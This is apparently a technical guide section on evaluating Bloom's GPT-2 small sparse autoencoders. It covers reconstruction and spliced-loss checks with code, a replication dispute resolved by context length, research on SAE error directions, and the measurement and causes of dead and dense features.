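The norm ratio is the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the original. It is usually a little below 1, only partly because of L1 shrinkage. If vectors are measured from their average and the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, 92.6% of variance explained already implies a length ratio of √0.926, or about 0.96. A participant in the discussion under *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* noted that the ratio gets worse in Bloom's later layers. A ratio far from 1 at any layer suggests a mistake in the input scaling or the decoder bias.

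Raw squared errors are hard to compare between codebases. The log in *Jbloom's workspace* gives 0.0099 for block 8, which the code above will not reproduce. Another reader quoted the relevant line of Bloom's code, which divides the squared error by the length of the centred vector. The code then averages over the 768 entries, while the usual definition sums them. For a centred vector of length 100 with a summed squared error of 760, this gives 760 / 100 / 768 = 0.0099. The same vector has 92.4% of its variance explained, close to Bloom's figure for the layer, so the training seems to have used the quoted line.

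If the error is scaled, it grows in proportion to the vector's length, as the L1 term does. The imbalance between early and late layers, which Bloom accepted as an explanation for his rising L0, may then be smaller than he thought.

### Replacing the vector in the model

Spliced loss is the model's CE loss when the SAE's output replaces the vector at the hook point. This code measures it along with two controls:

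```python
def unchanged(act, hook):
    return act.clone()

def reconstructed(act, hook):
    out = sae(act)
    out[:, 0] = act[:, 0]            # keep the first position
    return out

def zeroed(act, hook):
    return torch.zeros_like(act)

def loss_with(fn):
    losses = []
    with torch.no_grad():
        for batch in ref_batches:
            loss = model.run_with_hooks(
                batch, return_type="loss", fwd_hooks=[(hook_name, fn)]
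            )
            losses.append(loss.item())
    return sum(losses) / len(losses)

with torch.no_grad():
    base = sum(model(b, return_type="loss").item() for b in ref_batches) / len(ref_batches)

control = loss_with(unchanged)
spliced = loss_with(reconstructed)
ablated = loss_with(zeroed)

print(base, control, spliced, ablated)
print("rise in loss  ", spliced - base)
print("loss recovered", (ablated - spliced) / (ablated - base))
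```

The average over batches is correct only if every batch contains the same number of texts. For `control`, the code that inserts the reconstruction inserts the original vector instead, so `control` should equal `base` apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the measuring code is faulty, and `spliced` can't be trusted until that code is fixed.

SAELens has a shorter way to insert an SAE, `model.run_with_saes(tokens, saes=[sae])`. This call also replaces the vector at the first position, which can disturb the attention sink, so its loss may differ from `spliced`.

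### Bloom's reference values

Bloom published these figures for his twelve SAEs. The last column is the spliced loss minus 3.3, his figure for the unmodified model.

| Block | Variance explained | L0 | Spliced loss | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 3.32 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 98.37% | 14.68 | 3.33 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 98.07% | 18.80 | 3.37 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.75 | 3.48 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 33.14 | 3.44 | 0.14 |
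| 5 | 94.90% | 43.61 | 3.45 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 49.68 | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 93.08% | 57.29 | 3.45 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65.47 | 3.45 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71.10 | 3.45 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 53.79 | 3.52 | 0.22 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.16 | 3.57 | 0.27 |

The values are good enough for detecting a broken setup but not for judging small differences. Bloom's summary gives an L0 of 5 for the first SAE, but his table gives 12.24. The table's value is probably the one to use, since the rest of its L0 column agrees with the summary.

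The losses are less certain. When a reader questioned them, Bloom said he might have reported the loss on one very small batch at the end of training. He then measured again on more batches and found that the losses were still low, but he did not publish a new table. The loss at block 3 is higher than at the six blocks after it, which could be noise from using a small batch. The baseline is also rounded to one decimal place, so the true rise at every block could be up to 0.05 nats higher or lower than in the table. This possible error is larger than the rise listed for blocks 0 and 1.

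The code that calculated variance explained did not subtract the average vector. Bloom corrected the code, recalculated the values for two layers and got very similar results, so the column is still usable as a rough guide.

### Why loss recovered flatters these SAEs

Loss recovered, the score in Bloom's feature splitting table, takes the loss with the vector set to zero, $L_{zero}$, as its baseline:

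$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{spliced}}{L_{zero} - L_{base}}$$

Researchers first used this score for SAEs on MLP outputs. Zeroing one MLP's output removes one contribution among many, and the model still partly works. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything that the embeddings and all earlier blocks have computed. The loss then rises to around 10 nats, close to that of a uniform guess, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Bloom warned in his training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, that the score makes residual stream SAEs look better than they are.

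With an assumed $L_{zero}$ of 10, block 8 scores (10 − 3.45) / (10 − 3.3), or 98%, and block 11 scores 96%, although the loss rises nearly twice as much at block 11 (0.27 nats) as at block 8 (0.15 nats). An SAE could raise the loss by 0.67 nats, nearly doubling the model's perplexity, and still score 90%. Using the 11.28 nats from Bloom's feature splitting runs instead of 10 would raise all of these scores without any change in the SAEs.

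Gao and colleagues found the same problem on a much larger scale. Their SAE with 16 million features recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, but the loss with the SAE in place was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They think equivalent training compute is the more natural measure, but it requires comparable models of different sizes, and GPT-2 has none smaller than GPT-2 small. For this model, the rise in loss in nats is the better number to report, along with the base loss on the same tokens.

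### A replication that failed

In February 2024, soon after Bloom released the SAEs, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks tested two of them with his own code, for blocks 1 and 7. L0 and the L1 term agreed with Bloom's table. Variance explained was slightly lower, and Marks traced this to the missing subtraction of the average vector. The spliced loss, however, was far too high, and he thought it equally likely that the bug was in his code or in Bloom's. These are his results from a later run on OpenWebText, next to Bloom's:

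| | Block 1, Bloom | Block 1, Marks | Block 7, Bloom | Block 7, Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 14.68 | 15 | 57.29 | 59.2 |
| L1 term | 41.04 | 40 | 138.05 | 125 |
| Variance explained | 98.37% | 95% | 93.08% | 86% |
| Spliced loss | 3.33 | 6.45 | 3.45 | 4.38 |

Marks first suspected that Bloom's average included padding tokens, which are easy to predict and would make Bloom's losses look too low. Bloom replied that his data had little padding. He also generated text with an SAE in place, and it read about as well as the normal model's, which would be unlikely at a loss of 6.45. He suspected that Marks was reading the wrong hook point or using different text.

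Marks had already checked the hook point by confirming that activations from nnsight, the library his code used, matched those from TransformerLens. The agreement on L0 also suggested that the hook point was correct. The run on OpenWebText then ruled out the dataset as the main cause, since the squared error improved but the loss at block 1 was still very bad.

He proposed two further tests. The first was the control in the code above, which puts the original activation back in place of the reconstruction to see whether the loss returns to about 3.3. The second was for Bloom and Marks to exchange SAEs and each run his own code on the other's. If Bloom's code gave Marks's SAEs better losses than Marks's code did, the two programs were computing the loss differently.

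Bloom loaded one of Marks's SAEs and got terrible results, with a high L0 and a large squared error. Adding the decoder bias to the input first made the numbers reasonable, so he concluded that the two codebases treated the bias differently. Marks then pointed out that his own code subtracts the bias, as Bloom's does. When Bloom tried the same correction on Marks's other SAEs, it helped only some of them, and he withdrew the explanation.

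Another researcher, Logan Riggs, found the cause. He had loaded Bloom's SAEs and got results close to Bloom's for the first 128 tokens of a text, but performance fell sharply after that. Bloom had trained and tested on pieces of 128 tokens, while Marks's code used texts of any length. When Marks limited his texts to 128 tokens, he reproduced Bloom's numbers.

So neither had a bug that mattered for the loss. The SAEs work at the positions they were trained on but fail beyond them, much more badly at block 1 than at block 7. Marks argued for reporting the loss at both the training length and longer lengths, because otherwise someone who runs these SAEs on ordinary documents will get bad results without knowing why.

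Marks's own SAEs for Pythia-70m, another small language model, had no such limit, although he had also trained them on sequences of at most 128 tokens. The participants thought the most likely explanation was that GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each position, so an SAE trained on 128 positions was never trained to reconstruct the vectors for the other 896. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which encode position inside the attention layers and add nothing to the residual stream. Marks also mentioned that his training sequences varied in length, which might have helped.

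Nobody in the discussion tested the explanation. It is most convincing at block 0, where the input is only the token embedding plus the position embedding. From block 1 on, the residual stream vector has a much larger norm and the position embedding is a small part of it, so later blocks must at least be passing the effect on. Training the same SAE on longer texts could test the explanation, and Bloom said he planned to do this.

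The order in which the possible causes were considered is worth copying. L0 and L1 depend on the encoder, so agreement on those two metrics made a wrong hook point unlikely and pointed to the decoder, the loss calculation and the text. But L0, L1 and the loss were all averaged over whole texts, which hid a failure that began at position 128. Plotting the loss against position would have shown it on the first day.

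### Are the errors worse than random ones?

*SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (Wes Gurnee, 2024) tests whether an SAE's reconstruction error changes the model's predictions more than a random error of the same size. Gurnee used Bloom's SAEs and 2 million tokens, in 16,000 sequences of 128. At each token, he replaced the original vector either with its reconstruction, at distance $\epsilon$ from the original, or with a random point at the same distance. He then measured the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with the replacement.

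The reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer, and raised the CE loss 2 to 4 times as much. The whole distribution shifted, so the average did not come from a few extreme tokens.

Gurnee tested two simple explanations for the gap between SAE errors and random errors. The first was shrinkage. Rescaling the original vector to the reconstruction's length caused almost no divergence, and rescaling the reconstruction to the original's length didn't help, so the damage came from the direction. The second was that SAE errors at neighbouring tokens might add up, while random errors cancel. To test this, he replaced only the vector at position 32. The gap was still more than twofold at that token and the next, with one exception at block 11.

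He also compared individual reconstructions at block 6, each with 500 random points. Many did about as much damage as a typical random point, and many did far more. The bad cases had no obvious pattern, and rare tokens were not worse on average. But a token that was hard for one layer's SAE was often hard for the others.

The replies under *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* mostly questioned the baseline. A random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to every direction that later blocks read, so the model may filter out a random error as noise, while an error along real feature directions would change what those blocks compute. On this view, the large effect could even mean that the SAE has found the right directions and gets only the activations slightly wrong. Gurnee thought the argument made sense but didn't fit the variation between tokens, because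 if it were right, nearly every reconstruction should do unusual damage.

Another reply suggested that the SAE leaves some features out entirely, which would hurt more than adding a little noise to all of them. Gurnee had a similar idea. GPT-2's position embeddings alone span about 20 dimensions, so reconstructing position accurately could take 20 active features, which the L1 penalty discourages.

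Gurnee himself had raised the problem with the random-error baseline. If activations occupy only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the other 500 don't affect the model's output, half of a random error's squared length has no effect.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this possibility in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They repeated Gurnee's comparison and confirmed the gap against random directions. Most of the gap disappeared when they replaced the random directions with more realistic errors of the same size. These pointed along the difference between two activations from other texts, or between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. At block 6 the SAE's error did nearly as much damage as the covariance-matched one, but how closely the two matched varied between layers, and they could not explain why.

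*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that changes toward real activations affect GPT-2 more than changes in random directions do. So "pathological" was probably too strong a word for Bloom's SAEs. Their errors are about as harmful as other errors that look like real activations, but the rise in loss still needs an explanation.

Part of the missing information may be recoverable. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of an SAE's error. They hypothesize that this half contains features the SAE has not learned, and that the SAE itself introduces much of the rest.

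The comparison is simple to add to the code above. This function makes an error of the same size as the SAE's, in the direction between two other activations from the sample:

```python
def realistic_error(act, hook):
    size = (sae(act) - act).norm(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
    i = torch.randint(len(x), act.shape[:2])
    j = torch.randint(len(x), act.shape[:2])
    d = (x[i] - x[j]).to(act.device)
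    out = act + size * d / d.norm(dim=-1, keepdim=True).clamp_min(1e-6)
    out[:, 0] = act[:, 0]
    return out

print(loss_with(realistic_error) - base)
```

Gurnee recommended KL divergence over CE loss for such tests because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. All the model's other predictions could change without changing the loss, as long as that probability stayed the same. One person objected in a reply that differences among wrong tokens may be noise that doesn't need explaining. KL divergence is the stricter test, and it is the right choice for studying what the model would predict instead of the correct token.

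### The error term

With `sae.use_error_term = True`, the SAE adds its own error back, and the output is

$$\hat{x} + (x - \hat{x}) = x$$

so the features are available for reading or editing in a model that otherwise behaves normally. This is useful for experiments on single features, since the only change to the predictions comes from the edit.

Leaving the error term on also makes the spliced loss useless as a test, because even an SAE with random weights then gives a spliced loss equal to the base loss. The first code block in this section therefore turns the error term off. If the two losses are exactly equal, the setting is worth checking.

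The error term can also hide part of a feature's effect. The toy SAE from the introduction encodes (3, 1) with activations of 0.5 for features A and B and returns (2.5, 0.5), so its error is (0.5, 0.5). L1 shrinkage has left half of A's contribution, which lies along the first coordinate, in the error. Without the error term, setting A to zero gives (2, 0.5), which returns the first coordinate to its baseline of 2. With the error term, the result is (2.5, 1), and half of A's contribution is still there. An experiment that removes A this way would underestimate how much the model depends on it.

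In GPT-2 small, the error may also contain whole concepts that the SAE has no feature for. If removing a feature has little effect, the feature may be unnecessary for the model's output, or the error may supply the same information. To tell these apart, one can repeat the experiment with the error set to zero. The SAELens hook for this is named after the SAE's hook point, followed by `.hook_sae_error`. The error also needs to be zero in the comparison run, so that both runs have the same reconstruction loss and differ only in the feature.

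### How much does a rise of 0.3 nats matter?

Bloom originally described his reconstruction scores as pretty good, with every spliced loss below 3.6. One reader disagreed, arguing that a difference of 0.3 nats on the Pile, a large collection of text, is roughly the gap between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The reader added that a single SAE caused this difference. Tracing features through the whole model would require inserting several SAEs, and the total error might equal or even exceed the sum of their individual errors.

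Arthur Conmy, one of Bloom's mentors on the project, guessed that the comparison was about right, although the two losses come from different text and different tokenisers. He questioned whether the comparison mattered, since a model with an SAE inserted would have to match the original only if someone wanted to use it as a replacement. Explaining one narrow behaviour, or monitoring a model for signs of lying, requires a much less exact match.

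The critic answered that good results on a narrow task are too easy to get. On a single token, one can treat the whole activation vector as the only feature and reconstruct it perfectly, but the explanation will be worthless on the next prompt. A network has to handle all its tasks with a limited set of general algorithms. If a set of features can't reproduce the network's behaviour across ordinary text, they are probably not the variables those algorithms use, and predictions based on them may fail in new situations.

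Conmy doubted that networks are so tidy. He suggested that large models might owe their abilities to a huge number of simple heuristics, in which case a good account of one task need not fit into a good account of everything the model does. He also pointed out that published explanations of narrow tasks do carry over to new prompts, including adversarial ones. He admitted that it would be hard to prove either view of how networks work.

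Bloom partly conceded the point. He proposed to call the scores good only in comparison with his earlier results, and said it bothered him that SAEs didn't recover more of the model's performance. He compared this to DNA sequencing, where a fairly accurate reading can still have one or two wrong letters that make the gene useless to the bacterium that receives it.

The critic is right about claims that the features explain in general how the model computes its output, and a rise of 0.15 to 0.27 nats counts against such claims for Bloom's SAEs. Conmy's position is more convincing for the more modest claim that a feature tracks something in the text, because the feature's activations can be tested directly on new prompts. Claims about how the model does one task fall between these two. The relevant measure for them is the change in performance on that task when the SAE is inserted, tested on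 prompts that were not used to choose the features.

A good reconstruction score, including a small rise in loss, can't show that the features reflect what a model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing, often got reconstruction scores similar to those for the trained models. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe most earlier measures of SAE quality as proxies with unclear practical relevance, and test SAEs on eight different measures instead.

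### A short test protocol

For a first check, 400 texts of 128 tokens each, including BOS, are enough. That is about 50,000 tokens, and the vectors and their reconstructions take up roughly 300 MB. The texts should come from OpenWebText if the results will be compared with Bloom's. Gurnee used 40 times as many tokens, which is sensible for comparing SAEs but unnecessary for finding a broken setup.

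The tolerances below are rules of thumb for Bloom's SAE at block 8. For his other SAEs, you can apply the same margins to the values in his table.

| Step | Expected result | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the unmodified model | about 3.3 nats on OpenWebText | check the text, the padding and whether an SAE is still attached |
| Original vector put back | within 0.001 nats of the unmodified model | fix the hook code before going on |
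| L0 | 59 to 72 | check the hook point, the weight processing and the input scaling |
| Variance explained | 90% to 95% | check that the average vector is subtracted and position 0 left out |
| Norm ratio | 0.9 to 1 | check the decoder bias and whether the scaling is undone |
| Rise in loss with the SAE | 0.1 to 0.2 nats | plot the rise against position in the text |
| Realistic error of the same size | a rise of similar magnitude | if the SAE's rise is several times larger, look at the worst tokens |
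| Same tests on two halves of the sample | rises within 0.02 nats of each other | use more text |

The rise in loss should be fairly even across positions 1 to 127. To see where the SAE stops working, one can repeat the test on 256-token texts and compare the two halves of each. The last run should use the study's own prompts, since an SAE that passes on web text may do worse on code, dialogue or lists of names.

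## Dead, rare and dense features

Reconstruction scores average over the whole dictionary, so they can be high even when some features never fire. At block 0, Bloom's SAE explains 99% of the variance, although a fifth of its features are dead. Feature density, the share of tokens on which a feature's activation is above zero, shows both dead features and the opposite problem, features that fire on almost every token.

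### Measuring density

The code for the half-maximum rule already counts how often each feature fires, leaving out position 0. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the density:

```python
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

n_tokens = sum(b.shape[0] * (b.shape[1] - 1) for b in ref_batches)
density = count / n_tokens
log_density = torch.log10(density + 1e-10)

print((count == 0).sum().item(), "features never fired in", n_tokens, "tokens")
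plt.hist(log_density.cpu().numpy(), bins=100)
```

Feature densities range over several orders of magnitude, so the histogram plots their base-10 logarithm. A value of −3 means the feature fires on one token in 1,000. Zero has no logarithm, so adding 10⁻¹⁰ to each density puts features that never fired at −10, well away from the rest.

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* recommends reading the histogram in three parts:

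| Log density | Features there | Bloom's reading |
|---|---|---|
| the floor, here −10 | never fired in the sample | a large spike means the L1 penalty is too strong |
| from −5 or −4 up to −3 | the main mass | healthy, though the range varies with the model and the width |
| above −2 | fire on more than 1 token in 100 | a few are fine, such as one for tokens that begin with a space; many are probably a problem |

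A small sample distorts the left side of the histogram. In the 50,800 tokens of the reconstruction test, a feature that fires once has a log10 frequency of −4.7 and one that fires twice has −4.4, with no possible values in between. Many rarer features never fire in the sample, so they land at the histogram's minimum value and look dead.

The densities of all features add up to L0. At block 8, L0 is 65.47, so the average density is 65.47 / 24,576, or 0.27%, which is higher than the density Bloom reports for most features. If every feature fired on one token in 1,000, only 24.6 would be active on an average token. Features denser than that must therefore account for at least 40.9 of the 65.47 active features, even if most of the dictionary is rarer.

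### The sparsity file

Bloom calls the numbers in each SAE's sparsity file the log sparsity. Despite the name, a higher value means that the feature fires more often. Once the separate call for the sparsity tensor has loaded `sparsity`, three lines are enough to inspect it:

```python
print(sparsity.min().item(), sparsity.max().item())   # logarithms are negative
print((10 ** sparsity).sum().item())                  # should be near the published L0
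print(sparsity.argsort()[:20].tolist())               # the 20 rarest features
```

The second line checks that the numbers are base-10 logarithms and belong to this SAE, since the sum should be near 65 at block 8 only if both are true. Bloom suggests looking up the rarest features on Neuronpedia to see whether their dashboards are empty. The file is useful for a first look, but the listing in jbloom's repository doesn't give the sample size, so a claim that a particular feature is dead needs a fresh count.

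### Dead features in Bloom's set

Bloom published the share of live features at each layer. With 24,576 features per SAE, the shares give these counts:

| Block | Live features | Dead features, about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 4,900 |
| 1 | 83.4% | 4,100 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 4,900 |
| 3 | 86.3% | 3,400 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 570 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 70 |
| 6 to 11 | 100% | a dozen at most, if 100% is rounded like the others |

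The 100% is probably rounded, because in jbloom's training logs the ghost gradient term was still above zero at the end of training for blocks 6 to 9 and block 11. This term only applies when some feature has gone 5,000 training steps without firing.

Early layers may have more dead features because they have less to represent, so that 24,576 features are too many at block 0 and perhaps too few at block 8. The shared L1 coefficient may also be responsible, since it probably enforces sparsity more strongly in early layers. Bloom's table isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

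If thousands of features appear dead at block 8, the problem is probably in the setup rather than the SAE. The sample may be too small, or a loading mismatch may be making live features look dead.

### How many tokens it takes to call a feature dead

If a feature has density $p$ and tokens are independent, the probability that it never fires in $N$ tokens is

$$(1 - p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

The table gives this probability for several sample sizes:

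| Sample | Tokens | p = 10⁻⁴ | p = 10⁻⁵ | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks's replication | 8,192 | 44% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| The reconstruction test above | 50,800 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Bloom's feature dashboards | 3,145,728 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 73% |
| OpenAI's training criterion | 10,000,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| Bloom's training criterion | 20,480,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

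Marks found slightly fewer live features than Bloom and attributed the difference to his small batch of 8,192 tokens. Bloom agreed that this was far too few. Bloom's training code counted a feature as dead after 5,000 steps of 4,096 tokens without an activation, which is 2,500 times as much text as in Marks's batch.

A feature that fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens has about a 5% chance of never firing in a sample of $N = 3/p$ tokens. In a dictionary of 24,576 such features, over 1,200 would be wrongly counted as dead. The expected number of these errors is $24{,}576 \times e^{-pN}$, which falls below 1 when $N$ is at least about $10/p$. For $p = 10^{-5}$, that means a million tokens, or about 8,000 texts of 128 tokens.

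Rare features are even easier to miss because real tokens are not independent. A feature for astronomy might fire ten times in one article and not at all in the next thousand. If activations come in bursts of ten, a million tokens contain on average one burst from a feature with $p = 10^{-5}$, and the chance of missing the feature entirely is 37%. Many short texts from different documents are therefore better than a few long ones. The text also has to resemble the training data, since a feature for legal citations may never fire on film reviews.

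Even the training criterion classifies very rare features as dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains SAEs on artificial data with known features, reports that many of its "dead" features still fire occasionally, but too rarely to be detected in the window used during training. So "no activation in 3 million tokens of OpenWebText" is a more accurate description than "dead".

### Why features die

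A feature's encoder weights get a gradient only on tokens where the feature fires. If an update makes its pre-ReLU value negative on every token in the data, those weights stop getting a gradient. The L1 penalty pushes the values of all active features down, and a large step early in training can push a feature below zero on every token. After that, in an SAE like Bloom's, only a change in the shared decoder bias can bring the feature back.

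Some features are dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split a feature's value before the ReLU into a constant and a varying part:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Here $w_i$ is the feature's encoder direction and $\mu$ is the average activation vector. If $\mu$ is large compared with the variation around it, features that point away from it never fire (dead features) and features that point along it fire on every input (dense features).

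The ratio $\gamma$, the length of $\mu$ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations, measures the offset. For a ReLU SAE, the predicted share of features that are dead at the start is $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 tokens. At $\gamma = 1$, this gives one feature in 100,000, so probably none in a dictionary of 24,576. At $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3, it gives 39%. More features are dead in TopK SAEs, because a feature must also be among the $k$ largest to activate. With identical TopK settings, 72% of features were dead on AlphaFold3 and almost none on GPT-2, whose $\gamma$ is below 1.

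That result makes an offset an unlikely cause of dead features in the middle of GPT-2. It is weaker evidence about Bloom's first four SAEs, because the GPT-2 comparison used a middle layer. Simon and colleagues also don't cover features that die from sparsity pressure during the training of ReLU SAEs, and that pressure seems the likelier cause in Bloom's case.

### Bringing features back

Before he made this set, Bloom used resampling, which pauses training at intervals and gives each dead feature new weights that point toward activations the SAE reconstructs badly. He resampled three times per run. The loss spiked each time, and waiting for it to settle made the runs long.

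Learning-rate warmup, the gradual rise over Bloom's first 5,000 steps, is meant to prevent features from dying. Ghost gradients can't help during those steps, because the window for counting a feature as dead is also 5,000 steps. Bloom saw a fairly large improvement in the density histograms from warmup, but he never tested it together with ghost gradients.

Ghost gradients train dead features on the SAE's current error. To get a gradient for them, the code takes a dead feature's value $z$ before the ReLU, applies an exponential, which has a slope everywhere, and decodes the results. Bloom's code contained $\exp(\mathrm{ReLU}(z))$ where it should have had $\exp(z)$:

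| $z$ | Intended activation | Slope | Activation in Bloom's code | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |

A dead feature had a negative $z$ on essentially every token, so the ReLU output 0 and the exponential turned that into 1. The ReLU's slope is zero for negative $z$, so the encoder weights, which needed to change to revive the feature, got no gradient. The decoder directions still got a gradient, but because the activation was 1 at every token, they could only learn something like the average error.

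After his ablations, Bloom attributed the low number of dead features in the later layers to the smaller dictionary. He had cut it from about 50,000 features to about 25,000 once he believed that ghost gradients were working. A correct implementation of ghost gradients reduced the number of dead features further, but the published SAEs didn't benefit from it.

Small dictionaries can also have many dead features. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 20% dead features in standard ReLU SAEs with only about 4,000 features, in tests on Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B. The training recipe and the model must therefore matter as well as dictionary size.

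### OpenAI's auxiliary loss and current tools

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures, in an SAE with 2 million features on GPT-2 small. They made two changes. Each encoder direction started out parallel to its decoder direction, and an auxiliary loss, AuxK, trained dead features on the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{aux} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

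The estimate $\hat{e}$ uses the dead features with the largest values, typically the top 512. The loss is weighted by 1/32 and increases computation by about 10%. With both changes, only 7% of features were dead in the 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4.

AuxK would do little to revive dead features in Bloom's SAEs. Simon and colleagues point out that AuxK applies a ReLU, so it gives no gradient to a feature with a negative pre-activation. Many dead features in a TopK SAE have positive pre-activations but never rank among the top *k*, and AuxK can give those a gradient. In a ReLU SAE such as Bloom's, every dead feature has a negative pre-activation, which is why ghost gradients need the exponential.

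SAELens version 6 removed ghost gradients, and its migration guide lists no direct replacement. The library now always initialises the decoder with the method Anthropic published in April 2024, and scales the L1 penalty by the length of each decoder direction. It also starts the decoder bias at zero, while Simon and colleagues advise starting it at the geometric median. The choice should matter little for GPT-2, since centring the activations hardly changed their results on that model. *Aligned Training* constrains the weights during training to keep features from dying, and reports almost no dead features without resampling or an extra loss.

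### Are dense features artefacts?

Bloom thought dense features should be avoided, even though they help with reconstruction. Weakening the L1 penalty to save dead features tended to produce more dense ones. Google DeepMind's *Jumping Ahead* (2024) reported that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more features that fire on over 10% of tokens, and that these features tend to be harder to interpret.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that average interpretability scores hide the problem. Such scores usually come from a random sample of features. Suppose 100 of 24,576 features each fire on 20% of tokens. They would account for an average of 20 active features per token, nearly a third of L0 at block 8, but a random sample of 400 features would contain only one or two of them.

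Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith proposed a penalty on frequent features in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*. One reader objected that the penalty was ad hoc. If the model uses a few directions at nearly every token, the features for those directions should fire often. The penalty would then split them into features that fire less often, which might score better on interpretability but describe the model less accurately.

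Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether density comes from the activations or from the training. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions spanned by its dense features from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect. This suggests that density comes from the activations, because if training tended to make some features dense, it should have made new ones.

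They also sorted dense features by function. Some track the position in a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others distinguish content words such as nouns and verbs from function words, make next tokens that begin with a certain letter more likely, or affect how confident the model's prediction is. But they explained fewer than half of the dense features, and nearly all of this work was on Gemma. The removal experiment shows that dense features come from something in the activations, but not that each one has a meaning.

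For GPT-2 small there is an earlier inventory. Gao and colleagues examined the densest features in several of their SAEs at layer 8 and kept finding the same ones:

| Feature | Density, about |
|---|---|
| gets stronger later in the text | 40% |
| gets stronger earlier in the text, except at the first position | 35% |
| marks the first position, with weak and apparently meaningless activations elsewhere | 30% |
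| responds to repetitive text such as lists of dates or numbers | 20% |

Features that recur across separately trained SAEs are unlikely to be artifacts of a single training run. Three of the four track token position, which GPT-2 has at every token.

### Opposite pairs

Dense features often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Gao and colleagues suspected a failure of optimisation, in which the second feature cancels unwanted activations of the first. Sun and colleagues think the pair represents one quantity that can be positive or negative, which an SAE needs two features to represent because a feature activation can't be negative. They also found these pairs in a TopK SAE for GPT-2.

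The two explanations make different predictions. A feature can only cancel another if both fire at the same token, while the two halves of one quantity should never fire together. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that most frequent features have an opposite with which they never co-occur. This favours the second explanation, though not necessarily for every pair in every SAE. For two features `i` and `j`, the check takes a few lines:

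```python
di, dj = sae.W_dec[i], sae.W_dec[j]
print(torch.cosine_similarity(di, dj, dim=0).item())    # near -1 for opposites

both = ((a[:, i] > 0) & (a[:, j] > 0)).float().mean()   # a: activations, tokens × features
print(both.item(), (density[i] * density[j]).item())
```

The last number is how often the two features would fire together by chance. Two unrelated features with densities of 40% and 35% would fire together on 14% of tokens, so an observed rate near zero suggests that the features represent the positive and negative values of a single quantity.

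The same workshop paper found that the space spanned by the frequent features is consistent across SAEs trained with different random seeds, but the individual features are not. Dense features therefore seem to be real signals as a group, so the case for removing them from an SAE is weak. Labeling them individually is much riskier than interpreting them as a group.

### Effects on an analysis

Including dead features makes statistical tests only slightly stricter. A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so testing 24,576 features requires a p-value below 0.05 / 24,576, or 2.03 × 10⁻⁶. Excluding the 4,900 dead features at block 0 raises this threshold to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

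Rare features are a bigger problem. If a feature fires on eight of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 300 prompts and all eight are among the 61 failures, Fisher's exact test, which compares how often something occurs in two groups, gives a p-value of 1.99 × 10⁻⁶, barely below the significance threshold. A feature that fires on seven or fewer prompts can't pass even if all of them are failures, so testing it only makes the threshold stricter for the other features. Dropping such features before testing is legitimate if the rule counts activations over all prompts together, but a rule that counts them separately in each group would bias the test.

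Dense features crowd lists of the strongest features because they are active at many tokens regardless of topic. Neuronpedia's page for block 2, *2-RES-JB*, lets users adjust the search's density limit or sort results by density. Position features can also create false differences between groups of prompts. If the failed prompts are longer on average than the successful ones, a feature whose activation grows over the text will separate the two groups even if it is unrelated to the failure. Matching the prompts for length prevents this.

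Which features to leave out depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Leave out |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing or editing the vector | none |
| Comparing two groups of prompts | features that fire on too few prompts to reach significance |
| Describing one token in words | features above 1% density, listed separately |
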